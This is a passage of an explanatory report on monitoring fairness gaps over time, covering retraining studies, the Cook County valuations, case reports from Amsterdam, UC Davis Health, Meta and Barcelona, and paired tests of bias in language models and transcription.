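Even this dataset was too small for some questions. The 2013 test data included only about 2,600 women, and the uncertainty range for the gap in sensitivity for deaths ran from 23 points in men's favor to 22 points in women's. The researchers compared only Black and White patients by race. Asian and Pacific Islander patients had about 500 operations a quarter, which would mean 12 cases of pneumonia and 5 deaths at the overall rates.

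### Retraining on old data or new data

In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) did rebuild their models. They used data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict the weeks in which they would have repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date and compared four ways of retraining. The table gives the average gaps in sensitivity, in percentage points.

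| Groups compared | Never retrained | Latest batch only | Random sample of past data | All past data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female | 21 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Younger and older | 16 | 17 | 13 | 12 |
| Caregivers with more and less education | 25 | 20 | 15 | 17 |
| Higher and lower household income | 19 | 19 | 17 | 17 |

Retraining on the latest batch alone gave the smallest gap by sex and did worse than no retraining only for age, so the results are more mixed than the paper's conclusion that this strategy consistently widened gaps. The random sample is a useful control. It was about the size of one batch, so the difference between those two columns comes from which data the model learned from, not how much. Including older data gave smaller gaps in three of the four comparisons.

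Retraining also changed predictions for individuals, which a stable gap between groups can hide. Up to 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. More than a fifth of predictions flipped for 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income households.

Each batch had only about 20 participants, however, and *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) explains that small samples inflate gaps when researchers ignore which group each gap favors. If there is no true gap, one sample may show 4 points in favor of one group and the next 4 points in favor of the other. The average is zero if researchers count these as +4 and −4, but 4 points if they ignore direction. For two groups that both have a true rate of 50%, samples of 25 and 100 cases give an average gap of about 9 points if direction is ignored. Some of the gaps in the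 diabetes study could therefore be due to chance, although the study had many weeks of data for each person.

The same error can distort a comparison between an old model and its update. Suppose the old model has no true gap and the new one has a true gap of 5 points. With 500 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the old model's measured gap will still average 2 points. The measured increase after the update will therefore average 3 points instead of 5. Averaging the results from ten such periods makes the estimate look more precise but doesn't correct the error.

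Ceross and Zhu also simulated 2,000 audits, each with 1,250 people per period, to test whether updating had changed a gap by more than half a point. A common way of calculating the margin of error led to 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the other 1,919 audits undecided. An alternative calculation on the same data led to 376 correct conclusions and 43 wrong ones, including 13 findings of a reduction that had not happened. A team that tries several methods and reports the one with a clear answer is therefore more likely to be wrong.

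In a separate example with US census records, the effect of regular updating depended on how the records were weighted. Updating appeared to narrow the gap in false positive rates between Black and White people by 0.7 points when every record counted equally, but it widened the gap by 0.5 points when each record was weighted by the number of people it represented. Black people's false positive rate got worse under both weightings.

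### An update that adds a new kind of data

An update can also create a disadvantaged group that no demographic comparison would reveal. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 78,475 emergency department visits. The models predicted which patients the hospital would admit, using information available three hours after arrival. One update retrained the model on its old inputs, and another added laboratory results, which 83% of patients had by that three-hour point.

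Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest risk. Adding laboratory results raised the share of all admitted patients who were flagged to 38.4%, from 35.9% with ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no results yet, the share fell from 18.8% to 4.2%, and at a second hospital it fell from 22.6% to 4.9%. Doctors order fewer tests for patients who seem less ill, so the model had learned to rank untested patients lower.

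Two common checks would not have revealed the problem. Calibration among untested patients improved, because their average risk was lower than the retrained model predicted. The gap between the shares of White and Black patients caught in this group also shrank, from 5.4 percentage points to 0.8, because the model now missed nearly everyone. It caught 4.7% for White patients and 3.9% for Black patients, compared with 19.6% and 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

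Siddappa and colleagues recovered most of the loss by reserving the same share of the list for untested patients as those patients had before. The list then included 18.7% of untested patients who were admitted and 38.1% of all admitted patients. It included 11.7% of admitted Black patients without results, still slightly less than under ordinary retraining. The study compares versions of a model on past visits and doesn't track a gap over the years, but it shows why a team should check how an update performs for people who lack the new data.

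### A system in use outside medicine

*Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied the home valuations that set property tax bills in Cook County, Illinois. The county revalues the homes in each of its three regions every three years and leaves the values unchanged in between. Fairness here means valuing cheap and expensive homes at the same share of their market price. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher share, so their owners paid too much tax.

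In the southern suburbs in 2017, if one home sold for twice the price of another, the county valued the more expensive home at a share of its price about 27% lower than the cheaper home's share. That gap fell to about 23% while the 2017 valuations stayed the same, because prices rose faster in cheap neighborhoods, which brought the prices of overvalued homes closer to their official values.

The county then introduced a machine-learning model, one region at a time. In Chicago in 2021, the bias against cheaper homes fell by about half, although the statistical evidence for this is borderline under one of Liu's two main analyses. In the northern suburbs in 2022, the bias barely changed because the old values were already fairly accurate. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the model had no detectable effect. The market had already removed part of the bias there, and prices then stalled in the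 neighborhoods where they had risen fastest, leaving the new values too high. An evaluation of only one region would have attributed the market's effects to the model.

Liu argues that teams should audit when the market moves rather than on fixed dates. This is practical for housing because sale prices are public and new ones appear constantly. A hospital has no equivalent measure, but it can watch for changes in its mix of patients.

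The evidence on lending is weaker. *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) found racial gaps in selection rates of only about 1 to 3 points across its test years, with the largest shifts in 2020 and 2021. But the recession in those years was simulated, so the timing is weak evidence about real borrowers. *FairSense* (2025) simulated a lender whose decisions affect later applications, and in one run this feedback widened the gap between two groups until the system broke its fairness limit. A replay can't detect this effect because its predictions don't affect anyone.

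The designs differ in what they can establish.

| Study | Were the outputs in use? | What the design shows well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | No, a replay | Gaps over ten years, with and without updates | Few women, and only two races |
| Bilionis and colleagues | No, a replay | Effects of different training data | About 20 participants per batch |
| Siddappa and colleagues | No, simulated updates | Who loses from a particular update | Little information about change over time |
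| Liu | Yes | Drift while the outputs stayed fixed | Only homes that sold |
| *FairSense* | No, a simulation | Feedback from past decisions | Results depend on the assumed behavior |

### How often to check and whether to retrain

None of these studies compared monitoring schedules, so they can't show that quarterly checks are better than yearly ones. In the surgery study, four of the 12 updates came in 2014, the first year after training, and four in 2020, when the pandemic began. This suggests that a team with limited time could check more often after launch and during a disruption, and less often in between.

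However, those updates responded to overall calibration. Monitoring it can't replace checks by group, because a gap between groups can change without setting off an overall calibration alert. For example, the racial calibration gaps in the readmission and pneumonia models rose in 2023, but neither model had been updated since 2020.

The case for automatic retraining is weak. Never updating had drawbacks in both the surgery and diabetes studies, but updates left some gaps unchanged and made others worse. Before switching, a team can run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and compare sensitivity and false positive rates for each group. It should use patients whose data was not used to train either version. If the new version does worse for a group, the team can keep the old one, change the cut-offs or try different training data, then repeat the comparison.

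### What these records leave out about harm

A replay measures errors in predictions that nobody used. Davis and colleagues can show that a model would have missed a larger share of pneumonia cases among women than among men, but not that any woman would have received worse care. Surgeons might have noticed the risk anyway, or ignored the model for everyone. Once staff act on predictions, they also change the data the hospital uses to judge that model. According to the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, this changes the data used to judge other models as well.

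The property tax record comes closer to measuring harm because a valuation leads directly to a tax bill. Liu estimates that the Chicago reform was worth about $660 a year to the owner of a $200,000 home, relative to the owner of a $543,000 home. This figure is an illustration and assumes that the whole change came from lowering the cheaper home's valuation.

The missing evidence on harm matters most when a team has to decide whether to switch a system off. In 2022, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* raised the question of when a change in fairness should lead a hospital to pause a tool, and the later replays don't answer it. To answer it, a team would need to record what staff did with each output and what happened to the patient, and compare this with the care patients would have received without the tool.

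## Case reports: teams that monitored systems in use

In the four cases here, somebody had to decide what to do about gaps that affected real welfare applicants, patients, social media users and job seekers. Most of the studies in the previous section scored old records, so they required no such decision.

### Amsterdam's welfare applications

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. An investigation is unpleasant even for people who have done nothing wrong, because officials can request bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and payments may arrive late. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), from a joint investigation by three news organizations, the model used 15 characteristics, such as assets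 and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

The city chose its fairness measure before the pilot. For each group, it divided the number of people wrongly flagged by the group's total number of applicants, because it wanted needless investigations to be equally common in every group. Lighthouse Reports, one of the three news organizations, obtained figures for the original model that show how much depended on this choice.

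| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks worse for non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and for Dutch applicants in the last. The results conflict because about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones.

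The city also measured how often its own caseworkers wrongly flagged each group, which gave it a second baseline that few teams have. But it seems not to have published how large a gap would make it stop. In *Researchworthiness*, the project's official entry in the Algorithm Register, the city promised to monitor the model closely during the pilot but gave no such limit.

A team of fraud investigators and data scientists did the work in-house. The city estimated the cost at €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It also consulted its Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded the city to drop age from the inputs, but in March 2022 advised it to abandon the experiment. Lighthouse Reports later spent eight months on its own tests. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code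 to city staff, who ran it and returned only totals. The arrangement required some trust, and the city could not exactly reproduce all of its earlier results.

The first test, on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, went badly. The city tried to correct the model by changing how much weight each past case had in training. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. It did the reverse among applications that had not deserved investigation. The city then ran the corrected model on live applications in the spring and summer of 2023.

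| Stage | Wrongly flagged more often, by nationality | Wrongly flagged more often, by sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as often as Western | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | About equal | Men |
| Corrected model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and the share that turned up a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off was too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A low cut-off would explain the extra flags, but it doesn't obviously explain why the bias changed direction.

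Applicants with children were also more likely to be flagged wrongly, a gap the city had not looked for, and the correction for nationality had made it worse. The conflict between measures described in the first section kept this model from being equal on all of them, but a better model can still narrow several gaps together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed.

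The city's own account of the pilot is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which account of performance is right, partly because the sources disagree on whether caseworkers kept screening the same applications during the pilot. If they didn't, the city had no current results to compare with the model's.

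The result on bias may be better described as inconclusive. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, and Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22%. Suppose half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women. The 95% range for the gap would run from about 1 point in women's favor to 5 points against them. If the model instead wrongly flagged 20% of the men and 24.4% of the women, which is also a 22% difference, the gap would be just large enough to distinguish from chance.

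In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the project, and the city council agreed in April 2024. Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had recommended stopping it. He argued that the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify the risk. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say "this is not discriminating."

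Testing can't prove that a gap is zero, but a written limit on the gap, set before the pilot, would have given the team a standard it could pass or fail. The city also went back to relying on its caseworkers, who by its own analysis were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the same groups as in the pilot. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision." The city promised a report on caseworkers' bias but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

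### UC Davis Health's outreach model

UC Davis Health, a California hospital system with about 160,000 patients, built a model to predict who would need hospital or emergency department care in the next 12 months. Care managers review the people it ranks as high-risk, consult those patients' doctors and may offer extra help. Being flagged benefits patients, so the concern is about those the model misses.

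*Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a team that wrote a charter making equity a goal from the start. The team compared patients by race and ethnicity, gender, and how healthy their neighborhood was. It chose a cut-off score of 60 in advance, based on how many people the outreach staff could handle. The paper gives no limit on the gap between groups.

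Specialists in population health, equity and information technology met bimonthly for two years to develop and apply the framework. That means about 12 meetings or about 50, depending on whether "bimonthly" means every two months or twice a month. Gupta and colleagues say other hospitals could do the bias evaluation itself with a part-time statistician. This seems plausible, since most of the two years went into designing a process that others can now copy.

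They tested the model on 114,311 patients, using data from the year to October 2021 to predict outcomes over the following year. These are the results for unplanned hospital stays.

| Group | Hospitalized | Sensitivity | Flagged patients who were hospitalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 8.9% | 51.1% | 33.5% |
| White | 4.4% | 39.2% | 20.1% |
| Hispanic | 4.9% | 35.1% | 25.2% |
| Asian American and Pacific Islander | 3.6% | 30.0% | 20.5% |

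The model found a larger share of cases among Black patients than among White patients. But flagged Black patients were much more likely than flagged White patients to end up in hospital, which suggests Black patients had to be sicker to reach the same score. The model performed worse for Hispanic patients than for White patients on both measures.

The paper describes the model as slightly better calibrated for Black and Hispanic patients, but also as underpredicting their risk compared with White patients. Both can be true because the model overstated everyone's risk, but overstated it less for Black and Hispanic patients. It overstated risk because half of the patients in the training data had been hospitalized or visited an emergency department, a far larger share than in real life. When all patients share one cut-off, the smaller overstatement puts Black and Hispanic patients at a disadvantage.

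The hospital kept the cut-off at 60, which Gupta and colleagues say reduced potential bias for some groups and made full use of the staff. It instead changed the work around the model. Staff learned to collect data more consistently and began calling patients at different times of the month, because some had said other demands made it hard to answer the phone. These changes are sensible, but the paper has no before-and-after figures on who received help, so its conclusion that the framework "improved fairness" rests more on the process than on results.

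It also contains very little about monitoring after launch. Gupta and colleagues state that the team measured drift and reported it to an oversight committee, but they give no dates, figures or alerts. Everything in the table comes from a single retrospective check, which left out the 21.6% of patients with missing information, although the team found no important differences between them and the rest.

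### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta had far more money and data than either of these teams, and its limits came from a legal settlement. The US government had accused it of discrimination because its software showed housing advertisements to some groups more than others, even when advertisers hadn't asked for that. In June 2022 Meta settled with the Justice Department, paid the maximum penalty under the housing law at the time ($115,054), and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

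While an ad is running, VRS compares the people who see it with the people who could have seen it, and adjusts Meta's bids to bring the two closer together. For each ad, the settlement defines:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible views − share of actual views|

If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men get 40% of the actual views and women get 60%, the variance is ½ × (10 + 10), or 10 points. Meta knows users' gender from their profiles and estimates their race.

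According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the two sides agreed on targets in January 2023. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance had to be 10 points or less in 91.7% of ads for gender and in 81% for estimated race. They also agreed on targets for a stricter limit of 5 points. The Justice Department announced that a court would oversee compliance until June 27, 2026. Of the four organizations, only Meta had published limits that it was obliged to meet.

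The outside review was narrow. Every four months, Meta sent totals for each ad to Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and paid, with the government's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variance and compared it with the targets. It could not inspect Meta's systems and did not run test ads, so it had limited means of checking the totals' accuracy.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* describes test ads run by four researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. They placed 36 pairs of identical ads and labeled one ad in each pair as housing so that VRS would apply. At $20 an ad, the main experiment cost about $1,440 in advertising, which many research teams could afford.

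In all 18 pairs tested for race, the variance was above 10 points with VRS off and below 10 with it on. The variance for gender was usually small even with VRS off. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for eligible views, so they used the average of the ads with VRS instead. This makes VRS look better than it should, because any set of ads lies fairly close to its own average. The results for one ad, for a hair product, can be checked without that average because the researchers' lists were half Black and half White. Black users received 60–65% of the ad's views without VRS and 43–44% with it, which is closer to half.

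But on average, ads with VRS reached 9.82% fewer people and cost 12.02% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. The gap narrowed partly because the better-served group lost more exposure, which is known as leveling down.

The settlement allowed this because its measure counts views rather than people. An ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly balanced. The targets also give every ad equal weight, however many views it gets. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that a company could leave out the largest 19% of ads and still meet the 81% target, although those ads accounted for 78.9% of all views. They did not find that Meta had done this.

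When VRS found an imbalance, it acted automatically, usually within hours. Meta also voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads, where the settlement set no targets. In those categories, the hair-product ad's variance stayed above 10 points, not much better than without VRS. This part of the study tested only one ad on three audiences, but it suggests that the binding targets mattered at least as much as the technology. The researchers also tried splitting an ad's budget between groups, which reached more people in every group than VRS did and cost advertisers less.

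### Barcelona's job service

Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, helps employers find staff. Its analysts turn each vacancy into search terms, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist from the results.

Almost none of this followed a written plan. The analysts had no standard search terms or criteria for reviewing profiles, and they kept no record of whom the platform had left out. The agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions, and the vendor did not disclose how its matching worked or whether it had ever tested the matching for bias. As a result, nobody at the agency could have noticed a gap.

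The auditing firm Eticas later examined about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Its report, *Applied and Filtered*, came out in August 2026, nearly four years after the last record. Overall results for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but for mid-salary jobs, women's chance of being shortlisted was 79% of men's. Non-binary candidates' chance was less than a third of men's, although that figure comes from a sample of just 285.

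The records also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Their absence over five years looks more like the result of a filter or a recording rule than of many individual judgments, but the audit had no access to the platform's internal workings to check. It also had no data on candidates' qualifications, and 24% of records did not include gender.

The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, even though the agency had no way of tracking it. If the agency had started monitoring in 2018, it would probably have credited the monitoring with the improvement.

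### Whether an alert led to action

None of these organizations published a full monitoring plan with an alert threshold and a response for when it is crossed, so any finding of a gap counts as an alert in the table.

| Case | Limit on the gap | Finding | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, before the pilot | None published | Model wrongly flagged more non-Dutch applicants and men | Retrained the model |
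| Amsterdam, during the pilot | None published | Possible bias in the opposite direction | Stopped, and returned to caseworkers |
| UC Davis Health | None published | Lower sensitivity for Hispanic and Asian American patients | Kept the cut-off, changed data collection and outreach |
| Meta, housing ads | Set by settlement | Views out of line with the eligible audience | Automatic change to bids |
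| Barcelona Activa | None | No alert at the time; an audit found gaps years later | Nothing at the time |

Amsterdam acted twice without a published numerical limit, so one isn't essential. The city had an official with the authority to stop the project, and strong reasons to use that authority. A few years earlier, the Dutch government had resigned after wrongly accusing nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them migrants or children of migrants. Groot Wassink told the council that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify. A hospital testing an appointment reminder is unlikely to face that kind of pressure, so a written limit probably matters more there.

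At UC Davis, lowering the cut-off for everyone would have flagged more patients than the staff could contact, and lowering it for only one group would have taken calls away from another. A team in this position could decide in advance which of these outcomes it would accept. Otherwise, it may measure a gap carefully and then be unable to act on it.

Meta's response was the fastest and most literal. It reduced the variance in views as the settlement required, but the number of people reached, which the settlement didn't cover, fell. A plan with automatic responses therefore also needs to measure whether people are better off, for example by counting how many in each group receive the service.

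The pressure to abandon an algorithm often comes from outside. *The Fall of an Algorithm (2024)* collects cases of organizations abandoning algorithms. In New Zealand, a minister halted a model that predicted risks to children after concerns emerged during an application for ethics approval. In Idaho, a legal case over a formula for disability support ended in a settlement that restored the budgets the state had cut. Neither account attributes the outcome to a routine check for gaps between groups.

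### How cases come to be published

Four cases are too few to show how often monitoring works, and these four are not typical, because organizations that never check for bias have nothing to write up. Two organizations admitted that they hadn't checked, but only because journalists asked them. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its own model for bias.

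Journalists and hospitals also select which cases to report in opposite directions. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* acknowledges that earlier reporting, including the newsroom's own, concentrated on the worst uses of such systems. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, evaluated a framework that their own institution had developed. Newspapers and journals would have little reason to publish the experience of a team that monitored for three years, found nothing and changed nothing, although that experience may well be the most common.

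Requiring publication doesn't necessarily solve this. New York City requires employers to publish yearly bias audits of hiring tools, but a 2024 study cited in *Applied and Filtered* found that only 5% of the employers covered had posted one. Of the posted audits, 96% showed passing results. Employers with bad results may have kept them private.

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, searched for research on the governance of AI in US hospitals and found 22 eligible studies among 1,065 records. They concluded that hospitals underuse continuous surveillance and that analyses of bias by subgroup are missing. Because systematic reviews miss unpublished work, these findings are better evidence about the literature than about hospitals. Surveys of staff are a better guide to how many teams monitor at all.

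The cases also lack a comparison without monitoring. The paired ads come closest, but they compare ads with and without a correction, and the correction and its monitoring are parts of the same system. In Amsterdam, nobody knows whether complaints would have stopped the model anyway, or how many people it would have wrongly flagged by then. A hospital group could learn more by starting monitoring at different clinics on randomly chosen dates, then comparing how long gaps lasted and how many patients they affected. It would need to record outcomes at every clinic from the beginning, even where nobody was reviewing them yet.

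## Repeated controlled tests of language models in use

Most of the systems described so far produce a score or a flag, which a team can later compare with what happened. A language model that summarizes an interview produces a page of text, and an interview can have many good summaries, so the team first has to decide what makes one summary worse than another, such as leaving out an illness.

The output also varies from run to run, partly because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that even the underlying probabilities shift slightly, depending on which other requests a server is handling and which chip it uses. Most teams reach the model over the internet, so the supplier can change it without the team doing anything.

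### How a paired test works

A paired test gets around the lack of a right answer by giving the model the same text twice with one difference. If the summary of Mr. Smith's care notes lists his illnesses and the summary of Mrs. Smith's otherwise identical notes leaves them out, the team has found a problem without needing a perfect summary to compare them with. The steps are:

1. Collect a fixed set of inputs that resemble the real work, such as 200 old records without identifying details.
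2. Make a second version of each that changes only a cue to group membership, such as a name, a pronoun or a dialect.
3. Make a control version that keeps the cue but rewords something harmless, changing about as many words as step 2 did.
4. Run every version several times, with the same instructions and settings as in real use.
5. Score the outputs without knowing which version produced them.
6. Save the outputs, the date and the exact model name in the supplier's reply.
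7. Repeat the test on a schedule and after every change to the model, instructions or settings.

For step 2, Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, recommend using several names per group, because a single name may have associations of its own. Where the software allows it, they also recommend using the same "seed", a number that fixes the random choices, for both versions.

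Step 3 is easy to skip, but Yang, Levy and colleagues show why it matters in *Compared to What?* (2026). A model changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% when they only reworded one sentence.

### Separating a group effect from run-to-run variation

Suppose the trial team replaces its screening tool with a language model that reads a patient's record and answers "select" or "reject". The team runs the model on 200 old records with names typical of the larger group, then repeats the run three times. The figures are invented.

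| Change from the first run | Select to reject | Reject to select | All changed answers | Effect on selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 11 | 24 (12%) | −1 point |
| One sentence reworded | 14 | 14 | 28 (14%) | 0 points |
| Names typical of the smaller group | 22 | 8 | 30 (15%) | −7 points |

Swapping the name changed 15% of answers, but 12% change even when the text stays the same, so a team that ran only the name-swap comparison could overstate the effect of the name. The direction of the changes is more informative. Random changes go both ways about equally, whereas 22 of the 30 changes after the name swap went against the patient. If names made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 1.6% of the time.

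The 7-point gap is still a rough estimate, with a 95% range of about 2 to 12 points. More runs narrow the range, but only up to a point:

standard error of the gap = √[(V + 2W/R) / N]

Here N is the number of records and R is the number of runs of each version. W is the variance between runs of the same text, and V measures how much the effect of the name differs from record to record. The first row of the table gives W. If the model selects a given record with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance of one answer. A 12% disagreement rate therefore means W is 0.06. The differences after the name swap have a variance of 0.15 − 0.07², or about 0.145. Subtracting 2W, or 0.12, leaves about 0.025 for V.

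The standard error is 2.7 points with one run of each version, 1.6 with five and 1.2 with 50. No number of runs gets it below 1.1, because the 200 records are only a sample. After about five runs, adding records helps the team more than adding runs. Adding names also helps, although the formula leaves them out. If all 200 records used the same two names, the result might reflect those names more than the groups.

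### When the supplier changes the model

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran the same paired test in September 2025, in September 2026 and again five weeks later. The test asked models from five suppliers whether to invest in a startup, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Each round used 5,400 requests. Of the four models in the first round, two had been retired by the second and another was no longer available through the same service.

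The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated version name, but its results had changed. In 2025 it gave founders from elite universities 0.47 standard deviations more money than others, and a year later 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 for French names over White American ones had disappeared. The third round helps show how much of this could be ordinary variation. The elite advantage changed by only 0.01 in those five weeks, but for three of the nine effects, the change over the year was less than twice the five-week change.

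Taken together, the nine effects changed by more than chance would explain. No single change passed the strictest test, which treats the 36 founder names as a sample and corrects for multiple comparisons. The 2025 records also lack the supplier's confirmation of which model answered. Facchini uses the university advantage because it is large enough to track, and does not call it unfair.

Some models were much less steady. In Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the elite advantage rose from 0.71 to 0.88 in five weeks, although the model's name did not change. In OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. A team that tests only once before and once after an update could mistake such swings for an effect of the update. Running the whole test two or three times before launch, on different days, gives a better baseline.

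Replacing a model can also shrink a gap on one measure while widening it on another. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,400 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave them only about €9,400 more. Newer models aren't reliably fairer. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) compared five OpenAI models and found that most kinds of bias fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, then often rose again in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.

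Suppliers give between zero and six months' notice of changes, according to Facchini, and some changes are never announced. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, each a single model from a single supplier. They compared the probabilities returned and identified 37 suspected changes. None were at OpenAI, and 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download. No supplier confirmed a specific change, although one said it made changes regularly.

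This check would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints reached on a popular service supplied the probabilities it needs. It also doesn't show whether a change affected bias, so it is best used to trigger an extra paired test. A team that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids the problem, as long as it also keeps its software and settings fixed.

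### Bias in transcription

Paired tests of speech are harder because nobody can swap a speaker's voice and keep everything else the same. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, came close by testing nine models on about 26,000 recordings of US speakers who all read from the same set of sentences. A 2020 study they cite found about twice as many errors for Black speakers as for White speakers in five commercial systems. In the new test, Black speakers still had the highest error rate in all nine models.

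The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for White speakers. OpenAI's Whisper large-v3 had a much smaller gap, with 10.2% wrong for Black speakers and 9.4% for White speakers. A team that chose a model by the gap alone would pick Whisper and get worse transcripts for both groups.

A larger version of a model can also be worse for one group. On 511 recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper's error rate fell from 17.6% in the small version to 13.2% in the medium one, then rose to 19.0% in large-v3. About half of the errors in large-v3 were words nobody had said. Most of these were repeated phrases or words that filled out a sentence, but about 9% were invented content. In one case, advice to "grow sea monkeys" became "go and see what happens", an error that a researcher reading the transcript might not notice.

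These recordings were of people reading aloud, while interviews contain pauses. When Ginjala and colleagues added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper small's error rate for the worst-served accent rose from about 3 times its rate for the best-served accent to 15 times. A team could therefore get much larger gaps between accents in its interviews than in a test on clean recordings.

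### Bias in coding text

Researchers also use language models to label text, for example to mark which messages are angry. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) collected more than 4 million yes-or-no labels from 19 models. One experiment changed the name in a short biography. The other compared messages in standard American English with the same messages in African American Vernacular English. The table gives average changes in the share of "yes" answers.

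| Label | Black name instead of White name | African American dialect instead of standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Self-disciplined | −6 points | −15 points |
| Hireable | +3 points | −31 points |
| Professional in tone | Not reported | −77 points |
| Angry | Not tested | +15 points |

A team that tested only names would conclude that the models favored Black applicants for jobs. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) also supports testing several cues, because in its tests GPT-5.2's average results varied 5 to 18 times more between cues than between repeated runs.

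The name effects are the weaker evidence, because Törnberg compared them with zero rather than with the effect of a harmless rewording. Most of the dialect effects are too large for that to matter. Human coders might also call the dialect less professional, by convention, but the gap in anger ratings is hard to defend when the content is the same. A study comparing anger in two communities' posts could find a difference of up to 15 points that doesn't exist. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that such errors can distort a study's conclusions even when overall accuracy is high.

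*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, across four coding tasks, how well three models agreed with human coders depended mainly on how ambiguous the text was, not on the coders' demographic group. This result and Törnberg's can both be right, though they seem to disagree, because the 2025 study tested whose judgments the models match and Törnberg tested whose writing they mislabel.

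### Bias in screening papers and participants

A screening model can be consistent and still biased. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to choose papers for a literature review. The model gave identical answers on every run and found 91% of the papers that a human had included. Because its answers don't vary between runs, if a tester changes one detail in a paper's record and the answer changes, the edit must be the cause. But the overall figure doesn't show whether the missing 9% came disproportionately from, say, African universities.

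Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, tested that kind of cue in peer review. They gave GPT-4o-mini ten papers, varying the listed author among 40 invented names and the affiliation among four real universities, and collected 402,500 responses. In every field they tested, the model gave the same paper lower quality scores when the listed university was less prestigious. Effects on rejection were smaller and mostly disappeared after correction for multiple tests. Screening for a literature review is a different task, but the records often list affiliations too.

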